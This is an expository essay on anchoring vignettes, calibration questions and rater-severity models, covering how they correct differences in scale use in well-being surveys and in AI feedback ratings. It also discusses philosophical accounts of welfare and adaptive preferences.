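John and Carry appeared in a survey of 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2011) used the survey in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* to find out why Danes report such high life satisfaction. More than 90% of the Danes said they were satisfied or very satisfied, compared with just over 60% of the Italians. But Danes also gave the invented people high ratings. Nearly 80% of them rated Carry as satisfied or very satisfied, while fewer than 40% of French respondents did. More than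 20% of Danes rated John that highly, compared with fewer than 10% of Italians.

Angelini and colleagues then ranked the countries with and without the vignette correction, in both cases controlling for differences in income, health, family and other circumstances:

| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Most satisfied | Denmark | Netherlands |
| Least satisfied | Italy | Czech Republic |
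| Denmark and Italy | Furthest apart | No significant difference |
| Sweden and France | Below Denmark | Above Denmark |

Angelini and colleagues estimated that more than 95% of people in every country would call themselves satisfied if they used the Danish scale. On the Italian scale, the figure for Poland would fall to about 60%. In the published version (2014), they again concluded that differences in scale use explain much of the gap between countries.

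They find it encouraging that the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.58 to 0.90 between the satisfaction ranking and the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. This is weaker support than it looks, because eight of the ten countries had index values between 0.940 and 0.958, so their order on the index depends on tiny differences. The comparison also assumes that satisfaction should follow the index. If Danes really are more satisfied for some reason that the index leaves out, such as trust in their neighbors, a correction that brought the two rankings closer would be a mistake.

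The correction also reversed a comparison between women and men. In surveys, women usually report higher life satisfaction than men, even though they have worse mental health and more negative feelings (Kaiser, Muggleton and colleagues, 2025, *Two paradoxes in women's well-being*). For *Reversing the gender gap in happiness*, Montgomery (2022) analyzed how people in 102 countries rated their own lives and the lives described in vignettes. One vignette described a happily married 40-year-old woman with a middling income and severe back pain that keeps her awake at night. According to Gallup's *Research Demystifies the Gender Gap in Life Satisfaction*, women rated every vignette higher than men did, whether it described a woman or a man. After correction, women were less satisfied than men on average.

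The gender gap is small both before and after correction. In an earlier version of the study, Montgomery reported averages of 2.98 for women and 2.95 for men on a scale from 1 to 5, and a corrected gap of about 0.015 in men's favor. The correction reversed the gender gap but not the direction of the effects of income, education and marriage on life satisfaction.

Correction made even less difference in Tajikistan, where Beegle, Himelein and Ravallion studied how people judge their place in society (*Frame-of-Reference Bias in Subjective Welfare Regressions*, 2009). They suspected that poor villagers who rarely see wealth would place themselves too high, and rich people who rarely see deep poverty too low. In an extreme case, poor, middling and rich people could all choose the middle of the scale. Surveys would then understate how much money affects people's sense of their position.

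In a survey of 4,860 households, people placed themselves on a six-step ladder from the poorest to the rich. They did the same for four invented households, which differed in land, education, diet, clothing and winter heating. Only 89 respondents put the four in the wrong order, and the researchers excluded those respondents.

People used the ladder differently. Most put the poorest invented household on the bottom step, but 1,352 put it on the second and 140 on the third. Those who chose the bottom step rated themselves 2.64 on average, while those who chose the third rated themselves 3.12, although the groups' actual spending did not differ significantly. However, the coefficient linking a household's spending to its own place on the ladder hardly changed, from 0.630 without the vignettes to 0.631 with them. Recoding each self-rating by its place among the vignettes also left the main relationships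 much the same. In the published version, Beegle and colleagues (2012) again found very little bias.

These results are compatible with those from Europe, where generosity toward the vignettes differed between the groups that the researchers were comparing. A household that places everyone too high on the ladder also places itself too high, which distorts estimates of how many people feel poor. But if generous raters are about as common among the rich as among the poor, the link between spending and ladder position still holds. Ravallion, Himelein and Beegle (2016), in *Can Subjective Questions on Economic Welfare Be Trusted?*, found this pattern again when they added Guatemala and Tanzania. Differences in scale use cast considerable doubt on the share of people who call themselves poor, but caused only small biases in how other characteristics were related to people's ratings.

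Correction doesn't always change a ranking of countries, either. It made little difference in the 21-country comparison of conscientiousness, where standards varied little.

### Tough on others or tough on everyone?

The economist Angus Deaton (2011) thinks that vignettes replace one doubtful assumption with another. His *Comment on "Work Disability, Work, and Justification Bias in Europe and the United States"* responds to a study by Arie Kapteyn, James Smith and Arthur van Soest. In that study, Americans and Europeans gave similar ratings of how far health problems limited their own ability to work, but Americans rated the people in the vignettes as less disabled than Europeans did. Kapteyn and his coauthors concluded that Americans have a tougher standard for what counts as disabled, which they also apply to themselves, so Americans are more disabled than Europeans who give themselves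 the same rating.

Deaton suggests that Americans may instead be tough only on other people. Their ratings of themselves would then be accurate, and the correction would create a difference that doesn't exist. He considers this explanation and the original equally plausible. Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest report one finding that favors the original, which is that American workers are more likely than Europeans to have chronic conditions. That would be good evidence if a chronic condition limited work equally in the US and Europe and doctors in both places were equally likely to diagnose it.

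Deaton thinks the underlying problem is empathy. Researchers use vignettes because they doubt that people in different countries rate themselves comparably, but they must then assume that these people are equally good at putting themselves in someone else's place. They could add more vignettes to measure empathy, but would need still more to interpret the answers. Empathy also changes with experience. Deaton became much more sympathetic to other people's joint pain after having a hip replaced. Before the operation, even people who tried hard had little idea how disabled he was.

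This could bias a result if, for example, respondents who have arthritis rate Carry's life lower because they know what her arthritis is like. The method corrects for low vignette ratings as if they came from a harsh scale, so it would raise these respondents' own corrected satisfaction even if they had rated themselves by the same standard as everybody else.

Benjamin and colleagues describe a related concern, which they attribute to Deaton and others, that respondents may fill in a vignette's missing details based on their own situation. A rich person might picture John in a comfortable house, and a poor person might picture him in a cold apartment. The rich person would then rate John higher. The correction would treat this as generous use of the scale and lower the rich person's corrected satisfaction, which would remove part of a real gap between rich and poor. In Tajikistan, richer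 households did rate the two better-off vignettes higher, the opposite of what Beegle and colleagues had expected. Filling in details could explain this, but so could a real difference in standards.

The same doubts apply to the gender gap. Deaton mentions research on whether women are more empathetic than men. If they are, women may have rated the vignettes higher partly out of kindness they don't extend to themselves. The vignette correction moved the gap in Montgomery's earlier figures by 0.045 points, from 0.03 in women's favor to 0.015 in men's. If kindness toward others accounted for more than a third of that shift, women would still be ahead.

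### How the method's defenders reply

*Anchoring Vignettes* answers that the assumptions don't need to hold perfectly. Suppose a person's scale use distorts self-ratings by s points and vignette ratings by v points. Then

corrected rating = true level + (s − v)

Without vignettes, the error is s. If a person adds 2 points to their own rating (s) and 1.5 points to the vignettes (v), correction reduces the error from 2 points to 0.5. Correction helps whenever the two distortions go in the same direction and v is less than twice as large as s. The defenders think this is normally true because the same person, with the same biases, gives both ratings. They make an exception for people like the comedian Rodney Dangerfield, famous for complaining that he got no respect, who might rank themselves below the people in the vignettes purely because they feel inferior.

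This argument is good when raw ratings contain large distortions, but it doesn't settle the dispute about disability. On Deaton's reading, s is zero for Americans but v is not, so any correction makes their ratings worse. The formula gives the conditions under which vignettes help, but researchers still need to find out how large s and v are.

The defenders also argue that people usually judge others differently from themselves because they know less about them, whereas a vignette contains everything a respondent needs. This argument is more convincing for eyesight than for life satisfaction, because a few sentences can describe how well someone sees, but the description of John leaves out his temperament, his home and what he does all day.

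Their advice on writing vignettes makes this problem harder to avoid. They recommend concrete descriptions that cover only what the question measures, with names that match the respondent's sex, so that respondents imagine someone like themselves in every other way. This encourages respondents to rate themselves and the person in the vignette by the same standard, as response consistency requires. But a question about life satisfaction covers almost all of a person's circumstances, so respondents who imagine someone like themselves will imagine different levels of satisfaction, which violates vignette equivalence. The vignettes in the European and Gallup surveys specified age, income and family, but they could not specify every relevant circumstance.

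Asking people to imagine themselves in the situation doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to *Anchoring Vignettes*, respondents in many cultures react superstitiously or too optimistically when asked to imagine being paralyzed, and fewer people answer such questions.

### Direct tests

The best tests of vignettes use a trait that researchers can also measure objectively. King and colleagues asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across the road, and gave half of them an eye chart test. On the chart measure, where 6 is normal and higher is worse, the average was 10.8 in China and 8.0 in Slovakia, a considerable difference. Glasses were less available in China. The self-ratings showed almost no difference between the countries. After the vignette correction, the Chinese respondents' estimated eyesight was 0.46 standard deviations worse, in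 line with the chart.

Angelini and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2007 study by van Soest and others, in which vignettes brought people's judgments of their own drinking closer to the number of drinks they reported. Both results support the method, but eyesight and drinking are much narrower subjects than satisfaction with life, which has no objective test comparable to an eye chart.

Researchers studying life satisfaction have therefore relied on indirect tests. Angelini and colleagues checked whether respondents ranked the vignettes in the same order, and in every country at least 89% gave answers consistent with the overall order, in which Carry is more satisfied than John. They also estimated the model separately for Protestant, Catholic and formerly communist countries, and the results changed little. Both findings would be less likely if people had interpreted the vignettes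 in completely different ways. But people can agree on the order and still disagree about how good each person's life is. For example, Danes could think Carry's life is much better than the French do, while both still rank her above John.

Deaton proposes testing response consistency more directly by asking people to rate someone else who has exactly the same condition as they do. If they use one standard, the two ratings should match. Angelini and colleagues tried something close to this by looking for respondents who resembled John. They started with men of roughly his age and gradually narrowed the group to widowed men aged 55 to 65 who had children and grandchildren, did not work, had no serious limitations in daily life, and were neither among the richest nor the poorest. The correlation between the men's ratings of themselves and of John rose from 0.09 to 0.80. They found similar results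 for Carry.

Response consistency predicts this increase, but the final group was very small. A correlation also can't detect a constant difference between two sets of ratings. If every man rated himself one point higher than John, the correlation would be 1, even though none of them had used the same standard for both ratings. To answer Deaton, researchers would need to measure the gap between the two ratings and compare it across countries. A one-point gap would bias a comparison between Danes and Italians if it appeared only in Denmark, but would have little effect if it were the same everywhere.

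## Can calibration questions be built for ratings of AI?

Calibration questions are questions whose true answer is the same for everyone. Benjamin and colleagues used pictures as well as vignettes, because a vignette about someone's life leaves out so much that two readers may imagine different lives, while a picture of a gray circle looks much the same to everyone. No one seems to have tried the method on satisfaction with AI, although some annotation projects already use a similar one.

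### From gray circles to shifters and stretchers

Benjamin and colleagues recruited US workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2022. Of the 5,970 people who finished the survey, 3,358 passed the quality checks. Participants rated 33 aspects of their own well-being on a slider from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible"), and used the same slider for 18 calibration questions. In nine visual questions, they rated how dark a circle was, how curvy some lines were, or how large a region of an invented continent was. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information, and crime. The calibration questions came in sets of three, with a low, a middle and a high level on the same screen.

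Suppose that respondents on average rate three circles 30, 50 and 80, and that Dana rates them 50, 60 and 75. The average rises by 50 points from the lightest circle to the darkest, while Dana's ratings rise by 25, so Dana's stretcher is 0.5. Dana would give a 65 to a circle that the average respondent rates 60, which is the pivot, so Dana's shifter is +5. These two numbers are enough to translate any of Dana's other ratings:

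underlying level = 60 + (report − 60 − shifter) ÷ stretcher

If Dana reports a life satisfaction of 75, the underlying level is 60 + 10 ÷ 0.5 = 80. The average respondent would report 80 in Dana's place.

Real answers don't fall exactly on a line, so researchers have to fit one. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in a person's estimated shifter was 4.1 points, compared with a real spread between people of 7.9. For the stretcher, the error was 0.27 and the real spread 0.29. Because the formula divides by the stretcher, such errors can greatly change the corrected rating. If Dana's stretcher were estimated at 0.25 instead of 0.5, the reported 75 would become 100.

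For this reason, Benjamin and colleagues don't recommend correcting individuals' reports. To compare groups, they use the calibration questions to predict what each person would report for something at the population's average level. They subtract this prediction from the person's actual report and compare what is left. Averaging over many people mostly cancels the prediction errors.

The method can also correct for a rating habit that depends on how people feel. Suppose a good mood makes someone more satisfied and also makes them give higher numbers to everything, including circles. Subtracting the prediction removes the mood's effect on how they use the scale and keeps its effect on their satisfaction.

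### Does a habit with circles carry over to well-being?

Someone may give high numbers on every subject, or only on one, such as their health. Benjamin and colleagues call the first habit general scale use. Researchers can measure it with calibration questions about any subject, but measuring a habit specific to one topic requires calibration questions about that topic.

People who gave higher ratings to the pictures also gave slightly higher ratings to their own well-being, with a correlation of 0.12. The darkness of a circle has nothing to do with anyone's life, so this is evidence of a general habit of rating high or low. The correlation would be low even if the habit were strong, because people's well-being also differs. For the vignettes, the correlation was 0.39.

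The figure may be higher because people use the scale more similarly for two questions about life than for a question about life and one about a circle. Or people may have filled in the vignettes' missing details from their own lives, as they were instructed to do. In a follow-up survey, Benjamin and colleagues dropped that instruction and asked about other people's lives, and the correlations hardly changed. They take this to mean that people fill in details even without being told to. It could equally mean that filling in details made little difference in either survey.

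To find out how consistent scale use is across topics, they analyzed answers from 701 people to 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. For each topic, they measured how well a person's scale use on all the other topics predicted their scale use on that one. On average, general habits accounted for 56% to 60% of the variation. The share rose to about 76% without the pictures and the vignettes about public matters such as corruption. Again, either the remaining topics are more alike or the vignettes share a flaw.

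Pictures are the most likely to look the same to everyone, but they don't reveal rating habits that are specific to well-being. Vignettes about life satisfaction would reveal those habits, but people may disagree about how good the lives are.

Shifters are less stable than stretchers. When 2,472 people answered the 18 questions again some weeks later, only about 55% of the variation in shifters had persisted, so how generously a person rates seems to depend partly on the day. If a developer calibrated users only once, the shifters for many individuals would soon be outdated, though temporary changes would matter less in a group's average.

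### What the correction changed

The correction affected the results for anxiety more than those for life satisfaction. The table shows how many points on the scale went with each characteristic, holding the others constant:

| | Life satisfaction, raw | Life satisfaction, corrected | Lack of anxiety, raw | Lack of anxiety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married and not separated | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
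| College degree | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Each step up in religious attendance | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Adjusting for scale use removed half of the apparent benefit of religious services for anxiety, because people who attend more often also give higher ratings to circles and vignettes around the average anxiety score.

The researchers also checked the method using height, which respondents rated on the slider and separately gave in feet and inches. If the ratings had followed height perfectly, the standardized slope between the two would have been 1. Correction raised the slope from 0.49 to 0.85, and from 0.40 to 0.91 in a similar test with weight.

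This is encouraging, but the correction removes the spread in ratings caused by random error as well as by differences in scale use, and removing random error alone would raise the slope. In the well-being questions, random error accounted for about four-fifths of the variance that the correction removed. If the same was true of height, and the spread shrank as much as it did for life satisfaction, the slope would have risen to nearly 0.7 without any correction for scale use. The improvement beyond that is the better guide to how well the calibration questions work.

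Two well-being researchers, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, reviewed the paper in November 2025 for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, and both gave it 95 out of 100 (*Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being*, 2025). Kaiser considers the small changes for life satisfaction the paper's most important result, since they suggest that scale use may distort research on well-being less than many had feared. But nearly all the evidence comes from American online workers, and Kaiser wants the method tested in other countries and compared directly with the older vignette model with movable cut-points. Kaiser also doubts that any one question can avoid the trade-off between pictures and vignettes.

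Prati's main worry is that a large survey has room for two or three calibration questions at most, and Prati suspects that this is one reason why few surveys have adopted vignettes in 20 years. Estimating both a shifter and a stretcher requires at least two questions. In simulations with three or more, Benjamin and colleagues found that their group-level estimates became more precise at the usual rate as the number of respondents grew. This only partly addresses Prati's worry, because the simulated questions didn't have the flaws that real ones may have.

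The researchers replied in December 2025 that they would look into how few questions are enough. They are revising the paper with data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative panel, but no revised version seems to have appeared. The Unjournal's open questions for a March 2026 workshop still included whether calibration works in low- and middle-income countries.

### Shared items in AI annotation

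Annotation projects can measure scale use without adding any questions if several raters score the same material. Suppose Ines gives one answer a 6 and Jon gives it a 4, while Jon gives a second answer a 5 and Kim gives it a 6. Ines appears to be two points more generous than Jon, and Kim one point more generous than Jon. Ines therefore appears to be one point more generous than Kim, although they rated no answer in common.

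A many-facet Rasch model does this for all the raters at once. It comes from educational testing, where some examiners grade more harshly than others. It also allows for the fact that scores have a limited number of steps:

ln(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

Quality describes the answer being rated, and severity describes the rater. Difficulty describes the rating question, since a high score may be harder to earn for accuracy than for politeness. The threshold applies to the step from one score to the next. Suppose difficulty and threshold are both 0 and an answer's quality is 1. A rater with a severity of 0 is 2.7 times as likely to give the higher of two neighboring scores as the lower. A rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either.

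Severity is much like a shifter with its sign reversed. The basic model has no counterpart to a stretcher, and it assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes extensions that allow for response styles, changes in severity, and differences in consistency.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus shows how a few shared items can link the ratings of thousands of people. It contains 50,070 social media comments labeled by 11,143 annotators, who answered ten questions about each comment they saw. No annotator could have read every comment, but 70 reference comments received more than 200 annotations each, and the researchers used these comments to build the original scale.

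*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used this scale to compare nine language models with the human annotators. All nine labeled comments as hateful more readily than the median human did. If a developer had a language model score the shared items instead of people, the scores would therefore still depend on the rater's own tendencies.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea that each rater has a single severity. Severity changed significantly with the group that a comment targeted in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group they tested. For example, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted. Earlier research found that human annotators also label comments differently when the comments target a group they belong to. A severity measured on one subject may therefore be wrong for another, much as topic-specific scale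 use limits what researchers can learn about well-being from circles.

Shared items matter most when different raters score different things. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of AI and creative teamwork, four raters scored 148 submissions. The harshest rater's average score was 3.05, and the most generous rater's was 5.36. Because all four raters scored every submission, correcting for these differences left the teams' scores unchanged.

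*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) used a Rasch model to correct for rater harshness in 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 people to compare ways of summarizing news articles. After correction, two models trained on human feedback rose to the top of the ranking, above the summaries written by people. This change is harder to accept because most raters had scored every system's summary of each article they were given, so differences in harshness should have largely canceled out in the raw averages.

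Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each system, and their attempt to fit one model to all the systems failed. Scores from separate fits may not share a common zero, so the corrected ranking could partly reflect the method. They call the study a proof of concept, and it provides stronger evidence that raters differ in severity than that the corrected ranking is right.

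### A proposed design for AI feedback

Ordinary chatbot users mostly rate answers to their own questions, so no chain of shared answers links the ratings of, say, English speakers to those of Swahili speakers. A developer could create that link by asking every rater to score the same few transcripts. No published study seems to have tested this proposal.

Each rater would read three short conversations between a stranger and a chatbot, one with a poor answer, one with a middling answer and one with a good one, and score them on the same scale as their own conversations. The subject should matter about equally to everyone, such as how to get a stain out of a shirt. A question about a pain in the side would be a bad choice, because the answer is worth more to Rosa, who can't easily see a doctor, than to Karl, who can.

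Take groups C and D from the earlier example. C rates its own service 6 and D rates its own 7, but C's true satisfaction is 4 and D's is 7. Now both groups score a transcript that is worth 5 to everyone. C gives it a 7 and D gives it a 5:

C's corrected satisfaction = 6 − (7 − 5) = 4

D's corrected satisfaction = 7 − (5 − 5) = 7

This recovers the true gap of 3 points. The developer doesn't need to know that the transcript is worth 5. C rated it 2 points higher than D did, so adding 2 to the reported gap of 1 also gives 3.

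One transcript is enough here because the two groups differ only in their shifters. Groups A and B, who disagree about styles X and Y, also differ in their stretchers, so they need two transcripts, one poor and one good. If the poor one is worth 3 and the good one 7, A rates them 1 and 9, while B rates them 4.5 and 6.5. The two transcripts are eight points apart in A's ratings and two points apart in B's, so one point from B means as much as four points from A. B's reported preference for Y is 0.75 points, which equals 3 points on A's scale. A's reported preference for X is only 2 points, so Y correctly comes out ahead.

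The middle transcript tests whether a straight line connects the two groups' scales. If one does, their ratings of that transcript should fall on the line that the other two transcripts define. All the groups should also put the three transcripts in the same order.

### Where the design could fail

The most serious problem is that groups may value the transcripts differently. Suppose members of C use the scale as D does, but get 7 points of satisfaction from the shared transcript because they have nowhere else to turn for advice. Their 6 for their own service would then be accurate, and the real gap between the groups would be 1. The correction would still give a gap of 3, because the ratings are the same as they would be if the groups used the scale differently.

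Transcripts on several unrelated subjects would help. A general habit should raise C's ratings of all of them by about the same amount, while a special need for medical or legal advice should raise only some. But C's ratings would also rise on every subject if C got more out of every answer. Pictures could help separate these two explanations, since a dark circle is no more useful to C than to D. If C also rated circles two points higher, a general habit would be the most likely explanation. If C rated only the transcripts higher, the developer couldn't tell a habit specific to AI from a real difference in value.

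Groups may even disagree about which transcripts are better. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* handles such disagreement in judgments of racism by sorting annotators into clusters and giving each cluster its own severity scale. This preserves each cluster's point of view but leaves no common scale, which a developer would need to compare satisfaction across clusters.

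Translation can also make a transcript actually worse, because a friendly English answer may sound childish or rude in another language. Even an accurate translation may not be enough. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied how language models respond to harmful requests in ten languages. Some requests were unexpectedly hard for the models to handle safely in one language even though native speakers judged the translation perfect. The researchers tested which items behaved alike across languages before using them to link the scales. The same precaution applies to calibration questions for human raters.

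A developer could ask bilingual people to rate both language versions of a transcript. The results would need careful interpretation, since people tend to avoid the end points of a scale when they answer in a second language. If the developer used pictures instead, only the question and the scale labels would need translation.

Noise makes the design unsuitable for correcting individual users' ratings from a few transcripts, but it doesn't rule out other uses. If transcripts are as noisy as the questions in Benjamin and colleagues' survey, using three instead of 18 would raise the typical error in a person's shifter from about 4 points out of 100 to about 10. That error is larger than the real spread between people, so subtracting the estimated shifter from each user's ratings would often make them less accurate. A developer could pull the estimates toward the population average, as PEBS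 does, but with three transcripts that would remove most of the correction.

Groups are easier to calibrate than individuals. By the same figures, one person's rating of one item typically differs from the average by about 19 points out of 100, or 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. With 100 raters in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 0.27 points on the ten-point scale. A difference of 2 points, like the one between C and D, would be easy to detect, while a difference of 0.3 points would take several hundred raters per group. Adding raters would not correct the problem of a transcript that the groups value differently.

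Most users will not score transcripts without pay, since they seldom even press a heart. The developer could instead pay a random sample from each group and apply that group's average correction to all its members. Benjamin and colleagues suggest something similar for surveys that lack their own calibration questions. This could correct a comparison between groups if the people who accept the offer resemble those who don't. It would do little to correct the individual ratings that train a reward model, because demographic characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in shifters.

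A paid sample would also be a poor guide to voluntary reactions, because someone who rates a transcript when asked might never press a button unprompted. The design therefore suits surveys and pop-ups that ask for a score better than it suits heart and thumb buttons.

Finally, a rating habit measured on transcripts may not carry over to people's own conversations. If C's generosity added two points to its ratings of its own service but only 1.2 points to its ratings of the transcripts, the corrected gap would be 2.2, still closer to the truth than the raw gap of 1. But if C were generous only toward the transcripts, perhaps out of politeness to a stranger's chatbot, the correction would create a gap that doesn't exist, as Deaton fears vignettes may do.

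Deaton proposed a test in which people rate someone whose condition is identical to their own. This is hard to do for health or life satisfaction, but it would be easier for AI because a developer can copy a conversation exactly. Users could rate an answer they had received and, some weeks later, rate the same exchange presented as a stranger's. Because people often give different scores to nearly identical exchanges, the developer would need to compare the average gap between the two ratings across groups rather than rely on single pairs. If the average gap were the same in groups C and D, the developer could safely subtract the transcript ratings, even if both groups judged strangers' conversations more kindly than their own.

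## Which corrections preserve real differences in welfare?

Every correction keeps some differences between groups and removes others. To judge whether it removes the right ones, a developer has to decide what counts as welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. Shared reference items, such as transcripts or pictures that everyone rates, can sometimes separate a rating habit from a difference in satisfaction, which normalization and comparisons can't do. But none of these methods can detect a hardship that people have sincerely come to accept, and philosophers disagree about whether such people are badly off.

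### Three accounts of welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into the usual three kinds. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well if the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people even if they don't enjoy or want them.

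Suppose a chatbot wrongly assures a user that a mole is harmless, and the relieved user rates the answer 10. A hedonist would count the relief as a benefit, though later illness may outweigh it. A desire theorist would not, because the user wanted to find out whether the mole was harmless and only believes they have. An objective-list theorist would say the user lacks knowledge and may lose their health. So even if everyone used the scale the same way, satisfaction ratings would reflect what hedonists value much more closely than what the other theorists value.

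The three accounts also disagree about people who are deprived but content. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or social pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen agrees that happiness is valuable but doesn't believe this person is doing well just because he is happy. People can learn to be happy without something they still value.

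Sen thinks counting fulfilled desires is no better. People with little hope of getting something may stop wanting it to avoid disappointment, and those whom society treats badly may "lack the courage to desire" what others confidently want. Getting the little they still want does not make them as well off as someone who wants a lot and gets it. Sen therefore thinks that even an accurate comparison of the strength of different people's desires would give a distorted picture of their welfare.

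Sen proposes looking at "functionings", such as being well nourished, and "capabilities", which are people's abilities to achieve them. In one of his examples, the richer of two poor people buys and eats more food but is more undernourished because of a parasite and a faster metabolism. Sen thinks this person has the lower standard of living. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Suppose Rosa and Karl both get an accurate answer telling them to see a doctor today. Karl can do so, but Rosa lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor. A developer who checked only the answers' accuracy would miss this difference.

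Some desire theorists try to answer Sen's objection by counting what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In the Stanford entry's example, an orphan raised in a monastery can stay or take a job outside as a cook or gardener. He chooses to stay without knowing what the other lives would be like, so his choice is weak evidence that staying is best for him. Rosa's high rating is weak evidence for a similar reason, because she would want a list of warning signs if she knew they existed.

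### Is it paternalistic to discount people's own reports?

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster asks why people's wants should guide social choices if people adjust their wants to what they can get. He calls wants formed this way adaptive preferences. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. A utilitarian who went by the fox's preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for denying them to him.

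Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, thinks that Elster is suspicious of too many preferences. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and Nussbaum gave up a childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world. These changes resemble that of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour, but people are often better off for them. Nussbaum argues that we need an account of what people have a right to expect to tell which changes are regrettable. A survey might record lower expectations both when a user stops hoping that a chatbot will predict lottery numbers and when a user stops hoping to find out which pains are dangerous, but only the second user has lost something of value.

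Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government awareness program, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterward they washed more often, protected their food from flies, and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. They were pleased with the changes but much less content than before with what they lacked. A survey of their satisfaction with public services would probably have made the program look like a failure.

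Critics call this approach paternalistic and question outsiders' right to tell women what is good for them. Nussbaum replies that policy should neither treat all existing preferences as equally good guides nor ignore preferences altogether. The first view would mean that the women needed no clean water because they had not asked for it. Nussbaum wants governments to make important goods available and let people decide whether to use them. The Stanford entry makes the related point that a theory of welfare does not by itself justify interfering in anyone's life. Someone can think that another person is mistaken about their own good and still oppose overruling them.

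Nussbaum also gives weight to the women's later judgment, since they would not choose to return to their former lives. This is good evidence, but the program changed their ideas as well as their conditions. According to Nussbaum, Elster expects changes that come from learning to last and adaptive preferences to reverse when circumstances do. Someone with adaptive preferences might prefer the city when in the city and the country when in the country. A developer could test this by temporarily giving users a better version of a chatbot and then returning them to the old one. If they kept asking for the better version, they had probably learned something about what they wanted. If they soon became as content with the old version as they had been before, adaptation would be the likelier explanation, and their contentment would be weak evidence of the better version's value.

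The women may also have already preferred better conditions without knowing they could get them. In that case, someone only had to tell them what was possible, not overrule their preferences.

The charge of paternalism is weak if a developer discounts Rosa's 9 only to decide whether a clinician should check the answers people like her receive. It is stronger if the developer adds long medical warnings that users have said they don't want. Offering Rosa the warning signs and letting her skip them would avoid most of the problem.

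### What each correction keeps

The table shows how corrections affect a difference between two groups' average satisfaction ratings. Each row assumes a single cause of the difference. "Kept" means the difference still appears after the correction.

| Cause of the difference | Raw scores | Normalization | Comparisons | Shared reference items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure response style | Kept | Removed | Removed | Removed |
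| Low expectations | Kept | Removed | Removed | Removed if they raise scores for the shared items equally |
| Real adaptation of feeling | Kept | Removed | Removed | Kept if it doesn't affect scores for the shared items |
| Worse service | Kept | Removed | Removed | Kept |

Normalization and comparisons remove the effect of response style, but they also remove every other difference in level. The results for shared items depend on the assumption that response style affects ratings of those items as much as it affects people's ratings of their own service.

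Anyone who holds one of the three accounts of welfare would want to remove a pure response style. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, imagines an introvert and an extrovert who are equally satisfied, but the extrovert reports a higher number. If that were the only difference between them, turning every introvert into an extrovert would raise average scores without making anyone better off.

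They would also want to keep a rating difference caused by worse service, at least when the service leaves people less satisfied or without something they want. Sen and Nussbaum would look for bad service even where people don't mind it.

Welfare theorists would disagree about whether to correct for low expectations. A hedonist would keep the resulting difference in ratings if people with low expectations really felt more pleased, and remove it if they only gave higher marks. A desire theorist who counts people's actual wants would keep it, because people got what they hoped for. One who counts informed wants would remove it if people would have hoped for more had they known what was possible. Sen and Nussbaum would not accept that low hopes make up for lacking something as important as health.

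A hedonist would keep a difference that arises because people's feelings have really adapted, since on that view people who feel better are better off. A desire theorist would count it only to the extent that people wanted to feel that way. Sen would count the happiness as one good among several, but would not let it hide the loss of the others. Shared reference items therefore suit a hedonist best, provided the items really are worth the same to everyone.

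Comparisons can disagree with satisfaction even when everyone uses the scale perfectly. Sen describes a person whose tastes stay the same but who gets less enjoyment from everything than before. Here is a version with a chatbot:

| | Satisfaction with the old version | Satisfaction with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 7 | 8 |
| This year | 5 | 6 |

The user would have chosen the new version in either year. But they had the old version last year and have the new one this year, so their actual satisfaction has fallen from 7 to 6. A desire theorist could say that the user now has the better product, and a hedonist would say that the user is worse off, without either making a measurement error.

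### When contentment hides bad service

Suppose rural users get answers that would give most people 4 points of satisfaction, and city users get answers that would give most people 7. Both groups nevertheless rate their own service 7. City users give a shared transcript a 5, and the developer corrects each group's score by how far its rating of the transcript differs from theirs. The result depends on why rural users gave a 7:

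| | Own service | Shared transcript | Corrected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| City users | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Rural users who expect little of any answer | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Rural users who have come to feel content with their own situation | 7 | 5 | 7 |

If rural users expect little of any answer, the correction reveals the bad service by treating their low expectations as a habit of giving high scores. That is right if they only have a lower standard for a 7. But the ratings would be the same if low expectations made them more pleased with any competent answer. Their satisfaction would then really be 7, and the correction would remove 3 points of real pleasure.

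If rural users have come to feel content with their own situation, the correction leaves that feeling in their score. The corrected score measures their satisfaction accurately, but it hides the bad service they receive.

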